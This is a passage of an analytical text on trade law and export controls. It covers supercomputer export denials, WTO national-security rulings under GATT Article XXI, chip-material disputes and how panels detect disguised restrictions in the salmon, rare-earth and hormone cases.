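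Commercial protection is a poor explanation for this refusal, because India had no supercomputer industry in 1987 that could have threatened Cray, and Cray lost the more expensive sale. Two of the five indicators, the buyer's identity and the cost to the seller, suggest security fears. Rivalry between states also fits, since Washington did not want advanced technology to reach Moscow.

The refusal did create a small competitor. In 1988 the Indian government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing in Pune and gave it three years to build a supercomputer. Its engineers linked many transputers, small processors they could buy from the British company Inmos. They unveiled the PARAM 8000 in 1991, and India later exported a few. Indian accounts often credit the PARAM with forcing Washington to relax its controls. It probably helped to show that refusals were becoming less effective,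 but American and Japanese companies were by then selling parallel machines worldwide. The Stanford argument for a higher threshold would have applied without the PARAM.

PARAM also shows how refusing an export on safety grounds can lead to protection in the buyer's country. Engineers in Pune received public money and a captive market because the Indian government could not rely on foreign sellers. They would have had a much weaker case for either if Washington had sold India the larger Cray.

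### Cray's case against NEC

Cray openly used trade law to seek protection from a competitor. In 1996 the American organisation that runs the National Center for Atmospheric Research chose a supercomputer made by the Japanese company NEC for its climate models. Cray filed an anti-dumping petition that July. Dumping means selling abroad for less than the price at home, or for less than the cost of production. The US Commerce Department decides whether a company has dumped and by how much, and the International Trade Commission decides whether this has injured an American industry or threatens to.

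Before Cray filed anything, the Commerce Department had told the centre's government funders that NEC's bid was probably too low. NEC refused to take part in the investigation, arguing that officials had prejudged the case. The department therefore relied largely on the information it had, including Cray's, and set NEC's dumping margin at 454%. In 1997 the commission found that imports threatened the American industry, and duties took effect at that rate. A computer worth $10 million at the border would have cost its buyer $55.4 million. NEC lost its challenge in the American courts, and the climate centre never got the NEC computer.

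Cray could seek duties by complaining about the price of a Japanese computer in Colorado, so nobody needed to claim that the machine would endanger the public. Much of the harm fell on Cray's American customers, because climate scientists could no longer buy the kind of computer they had chosen. Cray later agreed to sell NEC's supercomputers in North America itself and asked the government to remove the duties, which ended in 2001.

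Japan and the United States were therefore partners in controlling supercomputer sales to countries such as India while they fought over sales to each other. The NEC case is poor evidence that this cooperation was cover for a commercial pact, because two companies dividing the world market between them would hardly have spent years in court over one order. The case shows more narrowly that when Cray wanted to keep a competitor out, it asked for a duty and did not have to invent a security risk.

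### The United Nations resolutions on peaceful uses

China has regularly raised the complaint against the supplier regimes at the United Nations. It sponsored the General Assembly resolution *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021), which passed on 24 December 2021. The vote was 78 to 53 with 32 abstentions, so fewer than half of the participating governments supported it. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) listed 27 sponsors when the resolution was in committee. Most were developing countries, but they also included Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A second resolution won 88 votes in December 2022.

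The UN General Assembly adopted a third resolution, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security*, on 2 December 2024. The Assembly repeated its 2022 complaint but now called the restrictions "undue and increasing". It criticised unilateral coercive measures that break international law and attempts to impose such measures through non-proliferation arrangements. It also asked for those arrangements to be transparent and inclusive, and accepted that nobody should abuse the right to peaceful uses to spread weapons.

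The resolution contains no accusation that suppliers are protecting their companies. Its sponsors object that the restrictions hinder development and that a small number of states write the rules. These objections would stand even if every licensing official were honest. The resolution gives no test for deciding when a restriction is "undue", which makes it easy to support but hard to apply. It encourages governments to keep talking and perhaps to write guiding principles.

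One of China's aims, according to its foreign ministry's *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution “Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses”* (2024), is to strengthen the role of the United Nations, where China has a vote, whereas it belongs to only one of the three regimes. Since August 2023 China has itself required licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, citing national security.

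The regimes have no common spokesman, and their members have mostly responded separately. The European Union voted against the 2022 resolution and defended the regimes as based on clear guidelines and control lists, according to the Elcano Royal Institute. A Spanish diplomat who wrote for the institute and has attended more than 30 of the regimes' plenary meetings thinks a universal body would be unworkable because every geopolitical quarrel would enter it. He wants the regimes to explain themselves better to outsiders. But he also reports that heads of delegation spend nearly half their time at the meetings negotiating a two-page public statement, which suggests they would find this difficult.

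Brazil gave a more sympathetic answer. When it took over the chair of the missile regime in 2023, it promised to seek a balance between controlling missile technology and the right to obtain it for legitimate purposes, Brockmann and Héau report. For the second year running, the members could not agree on a public statement at the end of the plenary, so outsiders had only the chair's own remarks to judge whether the balance had shifted.

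The latest resolution passed the Assembly's disarmament committee on 31 October 2026, Beijing time. Two days later, Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, welcomed it and said it was the fourth China had submitted since 2021, according to Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026). She said it urged governments to avoid restrictions that conflict with their international obligations. Like its predecessors, it leaves each government to judge whether its own restrictions conflict with those obligations.

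## How WTO panels review claims of national security

A WTO member can ask independent panellists to decide whether another member's restriction breaks trade law and whether national security excuses it. It must first request consultations with that member. If these fail, it can insist on a panel, usually of three people. The panel's report takes effect when the Dispute Settlement Body, on which every member sits, adopts it. Adoption is automatic unless a party appeals or every member objects.

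Trade law covers refusals to export as well as barriers to imports. GATT forbids most export restrictions and requires members to treat one another's trade equally. A government that licenses exports of a component to one member but not to another therefore normally needs an exception, and the obvious one is Article XXI, the national security exception.

### The text of Article XXI

Article XXI has three paragraphs. Paragraph (a) lets a government withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. Paragraph (c) covers action under the UN Charter, such as sanctions ordered by the Security Council. Most disputes concern paragraph (b), which lets a government take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action meets one of three descriptions:

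- it relates to fissionable materials or the materials they come from;
- it relates to the arms trade, or to trade in other goods that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment;
- the government takes it in time of war "or other emergency in international relations".

Uranium clearly fits the first description and a missile the second. A computer chip sold to a civilian buyer fits neither so easily.

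The main disagreement is about how much of paragraph (b) the words "which it considers" apply to. On the narrowest reading, a government decides for itself only whether its action is necessary. On a wider reading, it also decides what its essential security interests are. On the widest, it also decides whether its action meets one of the three descriptions. The exception would then be self-judging, meaning that a government could declare an emergency and no panel could overrule it.

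### The drafters' worry and the Swedish shoes

The United States proposed the wording of the security exception in July 1947, during talks in Geneva on a charter for an international trade organisation that was never established. According to *Separating the Political from the Economic* (Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen, 2021), the State Department had wanted a narrow exception that would constrain other governments, while defence officials had wanted to keep absolute authority over US measures. The officials chose "emergency in international relations" over "international emergency" to make clear that an economic emergency did not qualify.

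When the Dutch delegate asked what the terms of the security exception meant, the American delegate replied that too wide an exception "would permit anything under the sun". He wanted room for real security needs because the United States had had to control its trade closely in the two years before it entered the Second World War. But he also feared that governments would use security as a guise for "measures which really have a commercial purpose". *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) reprints the exchange and long extracts from the later panel reports.

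For decades GATT members handled security claims politically. In 1949, as Western governments were planning the CoCom embargo, Czechoslovakia complained that the United States was refusing it export licences. The United States relied on the clause about supplying a military establishment. The members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1, with three abstentions. In 1985 a panel examined the American embargo on Nicaragua, but its mandate barred it from considering whether Article XXI justified the embargo.

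The case closest to what the drafters of Article XXI had feared was Sweden's quota on leather shoes, plastic shoes and rubber boots, introduced in November 1975. Sweden argued that the decline of its shoe factories threatened its plans for supplying the country in an emergency. As a neutral country, it did expect to rely on itself in a war, and its army would need boots. But the quota covered imports from every country, and Sweden faced no crisis at the time. Many GATT members doubted that Article XXI could justify it. Sweden dropped the limits on leather and plastic shoes in July 1977, and no panel ever considered them.

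### Russia's transit restrictions

A WTO panel first ruled on Article XXI in April 2019. After annexing Crimea in 2014, Russia restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory on their way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. From January 2016, lorries and trains carrying these goods had to enter Russia through Belarus, with special seals and registration cards. That July, Russia banned the transit of goods that would incur customs duty in the Eurasian Economic Union, the customs union it leads, and of foods it had already stopped importing from countries that had sanctioned it. Ukraine complained to the WTO. Russia argued that the panel had no jurisdiction because only Russia could judge its own security, and it did not defend the restrictions under the ordinary trade rules.

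The panel replied that a tribunal has the power to decide the limits of its own jurisdiction. It accepted that the grammar of "which it considers" allowed the widest reading but rejected that reading on logical grounds, because the three descriptions exist to limit a government's discretion and would limit nothing if the government could decide for itself whether it met them. The panel added that GATT was meant to make trade predictable, which it could not do if a member's obligations depended on that member's will. It also found support in the debates of 1947.

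Whether an emergency exists is an objective fact for a panel to determine. The panel defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic quarrels do not count unless they also raise military or public-order concerns. Russia would not describe its emergency but asked whether, hypothetically, unrest in a neighbouring country would qualify. The panel relied on UN resolutions that recognised an armed conflict and on the sanctions other countries had imposed. It did not consider who was to blame for the conflict. Russia had adopted the restrictions after the emergency began, which was enough to show that it had taken them "in time of" an emergency.

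The government must also identify its essential security interests in good faith. The panel understood these as protecting a country's territory and people from outside threats and keeping order at home. Each government can generally decide which interests are at stake, but it may not relabel a trade interest as a security interest. The further the emergency is from war, the more precisely the government has to explain itself. Russia had mentioned little more than the security of its border, but the panel considered that sufficient because there was a conflict in a neighbouring country.

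Finally, the measure must have a minimally plausible link to the security interest. A defence fails if the measure is so remote from the emergency that nobody could believe the government adopted it to protect that interest. Russia passed this test too, and the panel then left it to Russia to decide whether the restrictions were necessary. The panel did not consider whether a milder restriction would have worked, although panels do consider this when governments defend health or conservation measures.

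Russia thus won the case, although the panel rejected its argument about jurisdiction. Russia still praised the ruling, saying that governments could no longer use the exception for mere economic protectionism.

### Evidence of a commercial motive

Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen doubted that security explained Russia's choice of which goods to ban. Passenger railway carriages with a top speed between 140 and 250 km/h incurred a 10% duty, so Russia banned their transit. Faster carriages were duty-free and could still cross. It is hard to see why the slower carriages would be a greater threat. They argued that a government worried about security would have stopped all traffic or chosen goods according to the danger they posed.

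The economic damage to Ukraine was large. Its exports to Kazakhstan fell from $2.1 billion in 2013 to about $400 million in 2016. Ukrainian exports fell almost everywhere in those years. In 2017 they began to recover in other markets, including Russia, but not in Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan.

Russia based its rule on customs duty, which suggests that it was thinking about revenue. Kazakhstan and Russia share a customs union, so a lorry could avoid Russian duty by declaring dutiable goods for Kazakhstan and unloading them in Russia. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen also suggest that Russia was retaliating for Ukraine's turn towards the European Union, since the rule caught most of the traffic. They call their findings preliminary, and they did not examine whether Russian manufacturers of rails and wagons took over Ukraine's orders in Kazakhstan, which would be much better evidence of protectionism.

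Even so, the study shows a weakness in the test. A government in a real conflict can add a commercially useful restriction to its security measures, and a panel that requires only a plausible link will probably accept it. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen still conclude that the ruling fitted the legal design of Article XXI, even though it failed economic scrutiny.

### Saudi Arabia and the pirated football

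In June 2017 Saudi Arabia cut all diplomatic and economic ties with Qatar, which it accused of supporting terrorism. Two months later the pirate broadcaster beoutQ began selling the programmes of beIN, a Qatari sports network, to viewers in Saudi Arabia and elsewhere. Qatar complained to the WTO that Saudi measures had stopped local lawyers from representing beIN and that the authorities would not prosecute the pirates. It alleged that Saudi Arabia's real aim was to promote its own media industry. Saudi Arabia invoked the security exception in the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, whose wording on emergencies is the same as Article XXI's.

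In 2020, the panel in Qatar's case against Saudi Arabia applied the test from the earlier Russia case. It found that a complete break in relations, together with accusations of terrorism, was a crisis serious enough to count as an emergency. It also accepted protection against "terrorism and extremism" as a sufficiently clear security interest, although Qatar objected that this was vague.

The panel found a plausible link to Saudi Arabia's security interests for only one of the two measures. Saudi Arabia was trying to end all contact between its people and Qataris, and keeping Saudi lawyers away from a Qatari client was at least consistent with that policy. But prosecuting the pirates would not have required anyone to deal with a Qatari. European football's governing body UEFA, the English Premier League and others had supplied evidence of the piracy, which also violated their own rights.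 The panel could find no connection between failing to prosecute beoutQ and protecting the country from terrorism, so it rejected the defence for that measure.

Only the panel in the Saudi case has rejected a security claim because the measure did not fit the threat. It did not need to determine whether officials wanted to help Saudi broadcasters, because the measure harmed people unconnected to the declared danger and did nothing to reduce that danger.

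### American steel tariffs and Hong Kong labels

In March 2018 the Trump administration imposed duties of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, saying that imports threatened industries the armed forces depended on. The defence secretary, James Mattis, had told the commerce department that military needs took only about 3% of American output of each metal. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye complained to the WTO, and the same three panellists heard all four cases.

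The United States argued that the panel could not review its decision to impose the Section 232 tariffs. It also described the world's excess steelmaking capacity as a crisis. *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports on the U.S. Section 232 Tariffs* (2022) recounts that the panel did not accept this as an emergency in international relations. In the Chinese case, the panel concluded that Article XXI did not justify the tariffs, in a report circulated in December (WTO, 2022).

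*The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report*, a blog post written on the day of the Russian ruling, suggested that Washington could easily point to an emergency, since American forces were fighting abroad, but would struggle to connect the tariffs to it. Instead, the defence failed on the question of whether there was an emergency. The panel never had to consider how taxing steel from Norway, a NATO ally, would make the United States safer, so the ruling is not a finding that the tariffs were protectionist.

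China had also argued that the duties were really a safeguard, a temporary barrier that protects an industry from a surge in imports. WTO rules allow safeguards only on conditions that the United States had not met. 小林 (2024), in *米国－通商拡大法 232条鉄鋼・アルミ措置*, a Japanese account of the case, explains that the panel considered whether the duties fell within the scope of another provision, not whether they complied with it. A government can therefore avoid the safeguard rules by claiming a security exception, even if the claim fails.

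In the Hong Kong case, the dispute was over a 2020 United States requirement that goods made in Hong Kong be marked as coming from China, introduced after Beijing imposed a national security law on the territory. Hong Kong objected that no other WTO member's goods had to carry another member's name. The United States replied that Beijing's suppression of Hong Kong's autonomy and democratic rights threatened American security interests. The panel, which also reported in December 2022, accepted that the United States and other members were highly concerned about human rights in Hong Kong, but found that the situation was not grave enough to be an emergency, according to The Star's *WTO rules for Hong Kong in its trade dispute with US* (2022). The panel reserved that term for something close to a breakdown in relations, and most trade between the two sides had continued.

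Together, the Saudi and Hong Kong rulings create an odd incentive. A government that wants to protect a restriction from review may do better to stop all trade than to refuse only the dangerous items. Saudi Arabia had cut all ties with Qatar, and the panel treated that as evidence of an emergency. The United States kept trading with Hong Kong and changed a labelling rule, and its restraint helped to show that there was no emergency.

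### The American argument that only the state can judge

The United States says it has held since 1947 that each government decides for itself what its security requires. In its submission in the steel case, *United States – Certain Measures on Steel and Aluminum Products* (Office of the United States Trade Representative, 2019), it accuses the panel in the Russian case of relying on the "logical structure" of the article instead of the ordinary meaning of its words. On the American reading, "which it considers" introduces a single clause that runs to the end of each description, so the government's opinion governs all of it. The United States then argued that a panel could not find such a claim inconsistent with WTO rules and had nothing to recommend.

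Washington also objected that the Russian panel had rejected the widest reading in two sentences. The Hong Kong panel's report, WTO's *United States – Origin Marking Requirement* (2022), devotes 34 pages to the question, compares the English, French and Spanish texts of the article, and also rejects that reading.

The later treaties that Weiler and colleagues reprint give the panels some support. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020 lets a party apply measures "that it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, and omits GATT's three descriptions. This shows that governments can write a self-judging exception when they want one. An American lawyer could reply that the newer text only makes explicit what GATT always meant, but then the three descriptions would have no purpose.

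The American objection about evidence is harder to answer. Russia gave the panel almost none, and Washington complained, with Ukraine's agreement, that the panellists had made Russia's case for it. Paragraph (a) entitles a government to keep secrets, and *The National Security Exception at the WTO* notes that no panel has defined how this right affects a review under paragraph (b). Governments will not hand over intelligence when a panel demands it, but accepting hints instead will let pretexts through. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen cite an older proposal that a government that refuses to give any explanation should lose the protection of the exception. They also suggest letting outside security experts examine the connection between a measure and the interest it is supposed to serve.

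Washington's critics have the better legal argument. A panel can judge whether an emergency exists without secret files, since wars and broken diplomatic relations are public, and the existing test leaves the choice of response to the government. But the American position also reflects the fact that a state will not give up a measure it believes it needs for its defence just because a WTO panel disagrees. After the Hong Kong ruling, a spokesman for the US Trade Representative said the United States would "not cede our judgment or decision-making over essential security matters to the WTO".

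### Chip materials and chips

In two disputes, neither of which has produced a ruling, the complaining government wanted to buy something. That makes them more like the technology denials in the earlier histories than the tariff cases are.

On 4 July 2019 Japan began to require a separate licence for each shipment to South Korea of three materials: fluorinated polyimide, photoresist and hydrogen fluoride. Makers of displays and memory chips need them, and Japanese companies dominated the supply. Japan said it had found problems with exports to Korea and had lost confidence in Korean controls. The concern was plausible, since hydrogen fluoride is used to enrich uranium and to make nerve agents. Japan also said it had only withdrawn a simplified procedure and returned Korea to ordinary licensing.

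South Korea thought Japan was retaliating for a 2018 ruling by South Korea's Supreme Court that ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans for forced labour during the Second World War. South Korea asked for consultations in September 2019. The two governments paused the case that November and resumed it the next year. The Dispute Settlement Body agreed to set up a panel in July 2020, but no panelists were appointed. In March 2023, after relations improved, Japan lifted its export controls and South Korea withdrew its complaint.

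Japan would have struggled to prove an emergency, because it still had normal relations with South Korea and both were American allies. It might have relied instead on the clause about supplying a military establishment, if it could show that the materials were reaching one. Commercial protection is a poor explanation for the controls, because the Korean chipmakers were the Japanese suppliers' best customers and the controls encouraged them to buy from Korean producers. Political pressure is a better explanation, but Article XXI would not excuse it.

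China's case concerns the October 2022 American controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. China requested consultations on 12 December 2022, three days after the steel rulings. Its commerce ministry said the controls threatened the stability of global supply chains, according to Inquirer's *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs*. The American government replied that the WTO was not the right place to discuss national security. The dispute has not reached a panel. USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* still listed it as pending in January 2026.

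US chip controls would be harder for a WTO panel to judge than the measures reviewed so far. The Hong Kong ruling suggests that tension between Washington and Beijing may not amount to an emergency, at least while trade continues. But the United States says it wants to keep the chips out of Chinese weapons programmes, so it could invoke the clause on military supplies, which no WTO panel has yet applied. The panel in the Russian case remarked in passing that "relating to" requires a close and genuine relationship between means and ends. A chip bound for a known weapons laboratory would meet that standard, but for one bound for a cloud company the United States would have to rely on the word "indirectly", which could cover nearly every civilian supplier if a panel read it loosely.

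China may not want a broad ruling, because it now controls exports of its own metals on security grounds. Even if China won a case under GATT, the ruling would cover only goods. A refusal to provide cloud computing or access to an AI model would fall under the WTO's agreement on services, which has a similar security exception. Neither agreement binds a company that refuses a customer on its own initiative.

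### What happens after a ruling

A government that loses before a panel can appeal to the Appellate Body, which should have seven members, three of whom hear each case. The United States has blocked new appointments since 2017, saying that the body had exceeded its powers. The Appellate Body has had too few members to hear an appeal since December 2019, and none since late 2020. Because the Dispute Settlement Body cannot adopt a report that is under appeal, a losing government can stop a ruling from taking effect by appealing, which lawyers call "appealing into the void".

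| Security claim | What the panel decided | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's transit restrictions | Accepted the claim | Neither side appealed, and members adopted the report in April 2019 |
| Saudi Arabia's treatment of beIN | Accepted the limits on lawyers, rejected the failure to prosecute | Saudi Arabia appealed into the void, and Qatar ended the dispute in April 2022 after relations resumed |
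| American steel and aluminium duties | Rejected the claim in all four cases | The United States appealed into the void in January 2023 |
| American labelling of Hong Kong goods | Rejected the claim | The United States appealed into the void in January 2023 |

Of these rulings, only the one that the defending government won has therefore taken effect. Other members have also appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body while it cannot hear cases. China and Türkiye did so after losing panel cases in 2023 over their retaliation against the US steel tariffs. LexisNexis' *WTO establishes panel on India automotive incentives and receives US tax appeal* (2026) reported that the United States did so again in February 2026, after losing a case about its clean-energy tax credits. Some members, including the European Union and China, have agreed to send appeals between themselves to arbitration, but the United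 States has not joined them.

An adopted ruling requires a government to change its measure in future but not to pay for past losses. The steel complainants waited more than four years for a decision, and a buyer refused a component for that long may already have lost its market. If the losing government does nothing, the winner can eventually raise its own tariffs in retaliation. Compliance can take decades. In May 2026 the United States was still submitting progress reports on rulings from 2000 and 2001 on its copyright law and its duties on Japanese steel, according to World Trade Scanner's *Leading Solar and Electronics Producer China Asks for WTO Panel against India* (2026).

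WTO members promised in 2022 to have a fully working dispute settlement system by 2024. They missed the deadline, and talks continue. Bahamas Trade Info's *Members consider Chinese request for dispute panel on solar, IT goods measures* (2026) reports that on 22 May 2026 the new chair of the Dispute Settlement Body, the Brazilian ambassador Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota, made a statement on advancing the talks. The United States has blocked the selection of new Appellate Body members for the 100th time, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. Appointing members would not settle who decides security claims, and the United States is unlikely to accept a revived Appellate Body that could overrule it on them.

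GATT already offers a possible compromise, the "non-violation" complaint, in which a government argues that a measure, even a lawful one, has deprived it of benefits it could reasonably have expected. American lawyers have said that governments can still bring such a complaint when Article XXI is invoked. The complainant could then withdraw trade concessions of equal value without any panel ruling on whether the security claim was sincere. A government that sincerely feared for its security could keep its measure by accepting the loss of those concessions, which would also take away some of what a protectionist government hoped to gain. But the remedy would do little for a small country that had been refused a technology, because raising its own tariffs would mostly hurt its own consumers.

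## How trade law detects a disguised restriction

WTO panels examine a trade restriction much more closely when a government justifies it on health or conservation grounds than when it invokes its security. In health and conservation cases, panels can compare the restriction with the government's treatment of similar risks, ask whether a milder measure would have worked, and check whether domestic producers face the same limits.

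### Why panels look at design

In 1996 the Appellate Body ruled on Japanese taxes that fell more heavily on imported spirits such as vodka than on shochu, a spirit made mostly in Japan. It said panels need not sort through legislators' many reasons for passing a law. The question was whether the tax protected shochu makers, and the best evidence was how the law worked, including how it classified drinks and how far apart the rates were.

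Judging a law by its design rather than its motives has practical advantages. Members of a parliament vote for the same law for different reasons, officials who want to help an industry seldom write that down, and the defending government holds most of the records. A ruling about design also covers rules written by sincere officials, which can shut out foreign sellers just as effectively, and it lets the losing government change its law without admitting that it lied.

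Measuring the effects on trade is not much easier. According to the WTO report on the dispute over Chinese rare earths, Japan argued that a panel attempting this would have to separate the effects of China's export quotas from those of its export duties, its poorly enforced production limits, a global recession and sudden price rises.

### The general exceptions in Article XX

Article XX of GATT lists aims, such as protecting health or conserving natural resources, that can excuse a breach of trade rules. A government has to pass two tests. The first is that its measure must serve one of the listed aims closely enough, and the standard depends on the aim. A health measure must be "necessary", while a conservation measure need only be one "relating to" conservation.

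The measure must then satisfy the article's opening clause, which lawyers call the chapeau. According to the WTO's *Analytical Index of the GATT*, a government may not apply a measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or that amounts to a disguised restriction on trade. Japan's trade ministry, METI, describes the clause as a guard against abuse of the listed aims. Bartels notes that it has been decisive in a number of disputes. In one, Brazil had banned imports of retreaded tyres because old tyres catch fire and collect water in which mosquitoes breed. The Appellate Body accepted in 2007 that the ban was necessary, but Brazil lost because it had exempted its partners in the Mercosur trade bloc for a reason unrelated to these risks.

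Whether a trade restriction is necessary depends mainly on whether there is a less restrictive alternative, a measure that would meet the same safety aim while blocking less trade. In an early example, Thailand hardly ever licensed cigarette imports, while its state tobacco monopoly sold its own cigarettes. The government argued that additives might make American cigarettes more harmful. In 1990 a GATT panel agreed that smoking was a serious danger, but said Thailand could protect smokers without protecting the monopoly if it made every seller disclose its ingredients, prohibited harmful additives and banned all cigarette advertising. In later cases the complaining government has had to propose the alternative, and the defending government has then had to show why it would not work.

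### Salmon, bait and aquarium fish

The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health (the SPS agreement) sets stricter tests. A government must base its measures on a risk assessment. It must also avoid arbitrary or unjustifiable differences in the protection it demands in comparable situations, if those differences result in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade.

Canada used these rules to challenge Australia's 1975 ban on importing uncooked salmon. Australia feared that the fish could bring in any of 24 diseases. Canada pointed out that Australia admitted other fish, including whole frozen herring for bait and live ornamental fish, that were known to carry some of the same diseases.

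Exporters gut salmon before shipping it and buyers usually cook it, whereas anglers put bait straight into the water. The experts who advised the WTO panel said that an outbreak would have much the same consequences whichever fish brought the disease. Reports commissioned by Australia's government had described the distinction between salmon and other fish as arbitrary and treated live fish and bait as high risks. Between 1988 and 1995 Australia imported about 57.7 million live freshwater ornamental fish and 1.2 million saltwater ones. It quarantined the freshwater fish for at least 14 days, but the panel found no specific health controls for bait herring.

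Australia replied that it was reviewing its rules for the other fish, and that the two situations were not comparable unless they involved the same diseases. The panel held that one shared disease was enough. Otherwise a government could defeat every comparison by adding diseases to its list until no other product carried all of them. Canada had produced enough evidence for the panel to presume that bait was riskier, though not with scientific certainty, and Australia had not rebutted that evidence.

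In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body agreed that the ban was a disguised restriction. It relied on three "warning signals" and two additional factors, none of which the panel had treated as sufficient by itself:

- Australia's unequal treatment was arbitrary, because fish that were at least as risky could enter.
- The difference was large, since Australia banned one product and tolerated the others.
- Australia had no proper risk assessment. The Appellate Body called this a strong indication that a measure is not really about health.
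- A draft report in 1995 had recommended admitting the salmon under conditions, but the final report in 1996 kept the ban without explaining the change. The panel thought pressure to protect the Australian salmon industry might have been the reason.
- Australia might not have controlled the movement of salmon inside the country as strictly. The Appellate Body gave these doubts little weight.

The Appellate Body rejected a sixth factor, discrimination between salmon and the other fish, because it repeated the first signal. Critics of export controls can make the same mistake by describing one unequal refusal in several ways and counting each description as further evidence.

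The fourth factor came close to a finding about motive, but the panel inferred the pressure from a change in published documents and did not need ministers' letters or lobbyists' testimony.

### Why a milder measure needs a stated level of risk

Canada also argued that Australia could have used a milder measure. Under the SPS agreement, the alternative must be technically and economically feasible, achieve the government's chosen level of protection and restrict trade significantly less. Australia's 1996 report listed five options, including admitting gutted and filleted fish with inspection certificates. The WTO's Appellate Body could not decide whether any of them gave enough protection, because the report had not assessed how well each reduced the risk and the panel had compared them with the wrong measure. Australia's poor risk assessment therefore helped it under this test, although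 it counted against Australia under the others.

The Appellate Body also insisted that governments choose their own level of protection. Australia had said it wanted a "very conservative" level but not zero risk, although a complete ban implies a zero-risk level.

Suppose a government accepts one outbreak every 1,000 years. If inspected salmon fillets would cause one every 2,000 years, they meet that level and a ban is stricter than necessary. If the government accepts no outbreaks, only a ban meets its level. But if it also allows imports of bait that causes one outbreak every 500 years, it has to explain why it tolerates that risk and not the much smaller risk from salmon. Claiming zero tolerance therefore lets the government pass the test for alternatives but makes it more vulnerable under the test for consistency.

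If a government does not state clearly enough what level of risk it accepts, a panel may infer that level from the measure. For a ban, the inferred level would be zero, so a complainant would probably have to rely on consistency there too.

*The WTO Panel Decision on Australia's Salmon Import Guidelines* (Taylor, 2000) reports that Australia lifted its ban on 19 July 1999 and announced new import rules, which Canada also challenged. The two governments later reached an understanding, which Australia's ambassador, Raby, set out in a letter, *Dispute Settlement*. Australia refused to approve processing plants for imported salmon in Tasmania and parts of Victoria and New South Wales, and treated the sale of salmon scraps to bait shops as an unacceptable risk. These limits covered the main ways in which dead fish might infect live ones, while still allowing people to eat imported salmon.

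### China's rare earths

Trade law has come closest to judging foreclosure in the dispute over rare earths, 17 elements used in products such as magnets and lamps. China mined more than 90% of the world's supply and set export quotas on rare earths and on the metals tungsten and molybdenum. The United States, the European Union and Japan complained in 2012.

China conceded that the quotas broke GATT's rule against export restrictions, but defended them as conservation. Article XX accepts that defence only if the government also restricts "domestic production or consumption". A country that is really running out of a metal has reason to limit its own use too.

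Suppose China mines 100 tonnes of a metal a year and exports 50. If it cuts exports to 30 but still mines 100, it conserves nothing. Chinese manufacturers now have 70 tonnes to buy instead of 50, so they pay less, while their foreign competitors bid against one another for the remaining 30. A foreign magnet maker might move its factory to China to get the metal. Salop and Scheffman described how firms raise their rivals' costs, and here a government does it for a whole industry.

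China did have limits on mining and production, and the panel accepted that it had a comprehensive conservation policy. But it found that the domestic limits were not real restrictions, and the WTO report summarises how it rejected China's explanations of the quotas:

| China's explanation of the export quotas | The panel's answer |
|---|---|
| They stop the smuggling of illegally mined metal | They also block legally produced metal |
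| They discourage illegal mining | They do nothing about illegal metal sold inside China |
| They warn foreign buyers to find other sources | They may also encourage Chinese buyers to use more |
| They guard against sudden surges in demand | That is industrial policy, not conservation |
| They divide a limited supply between buyers | Dividing the metal does not conserve it |

The panel concluded that China seemed to have designed the quotas to reserve metal for its own users. It found that China had restricted exports to manufacturers in other countries while favouring their Chinese competitors, according to *WTO Law and the Right to Regulate*, a note from the American Society of International Law.

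The export duties were a separate problem because China had promised to eliminate most of them when it joined the WTO, and the panel held that Article XX could not excuse a breach of that promise. China defended the duties as protecting health, apparently because it had no matching domestic restriction to support a conservation defence, as Bond and Trachtman (2016) point out in *China–Rare Earths*.

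In 2014 the Appellate Body upheld the result but rejected the panel's requirement that China divide the burden of conservation evenly between foreign and domestic users. It found no separate requirement of "even-handedness" in the conservation exception. Bond and Trachtman argue that the opening clause's ban on discrimination should ensure even-handedness instead. Otherwise, a government could pair a severe limit on exports with a real but trivial limit at home.

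China dropped the quotas at the start of 2015. In April 2025 it began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths, citing national security. A complainant would now face a defence under Article XXI, which does not require China to restrict its own manufacturers.

### When unequal treatment was not enough

The European Community banned the use of six growth hormones in cattle and the import of beef from treated animals. The United States and Canada, where farmers used the hormones widely, complained that the ban protected European beef producers.

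When the United States and Canada challenged Europe's ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, they compared it with Europe's rules on carbadox, an antimicrobial drug that pig farmers could add to piglets' feed even though it was known to cause cancer. Europe allowed no residues of the hormones in meat but set no limit for carbadox. In its 1998 ruling, the WTO's Appellate Body rejected several European explanations for this difference and agreed that it was unjustifiable. It also found that Europe had no adequate risk assessment for the ban.

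The panel had gone further and called the ban a disguised restriction. It noted that Europe had a beef surplus, while its pork industry competed internationally and might have more need of growth promoters, and that European farmers had treated a smaller share of their cattle before the ban than North American farmers had. The Appellate Body reversed this finding. European farmers were forbidden to use the hormones too, and nobody had suggested that beef producers had lobbied for the import ban. Legislative records showed deep public anxiety about cancer and scandals over black-market drugs.

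The salmon ruling came later the same year, and the first three kinds of evidence were the same in both disputes.

| Evidence | Hormones | Salmon |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary or unjustifiable difference in treatment | Yes | Yes |
| A ban on one product beside tolerance of another | Yes | Yes |
| No adequate risk assessment | Yes | Yes |
| Comparable limits on domestic producers | Yes | Doubtful |
| Unexplained reversal by officials | None noted | Yes |
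| Disguised restriction | No | Yes |

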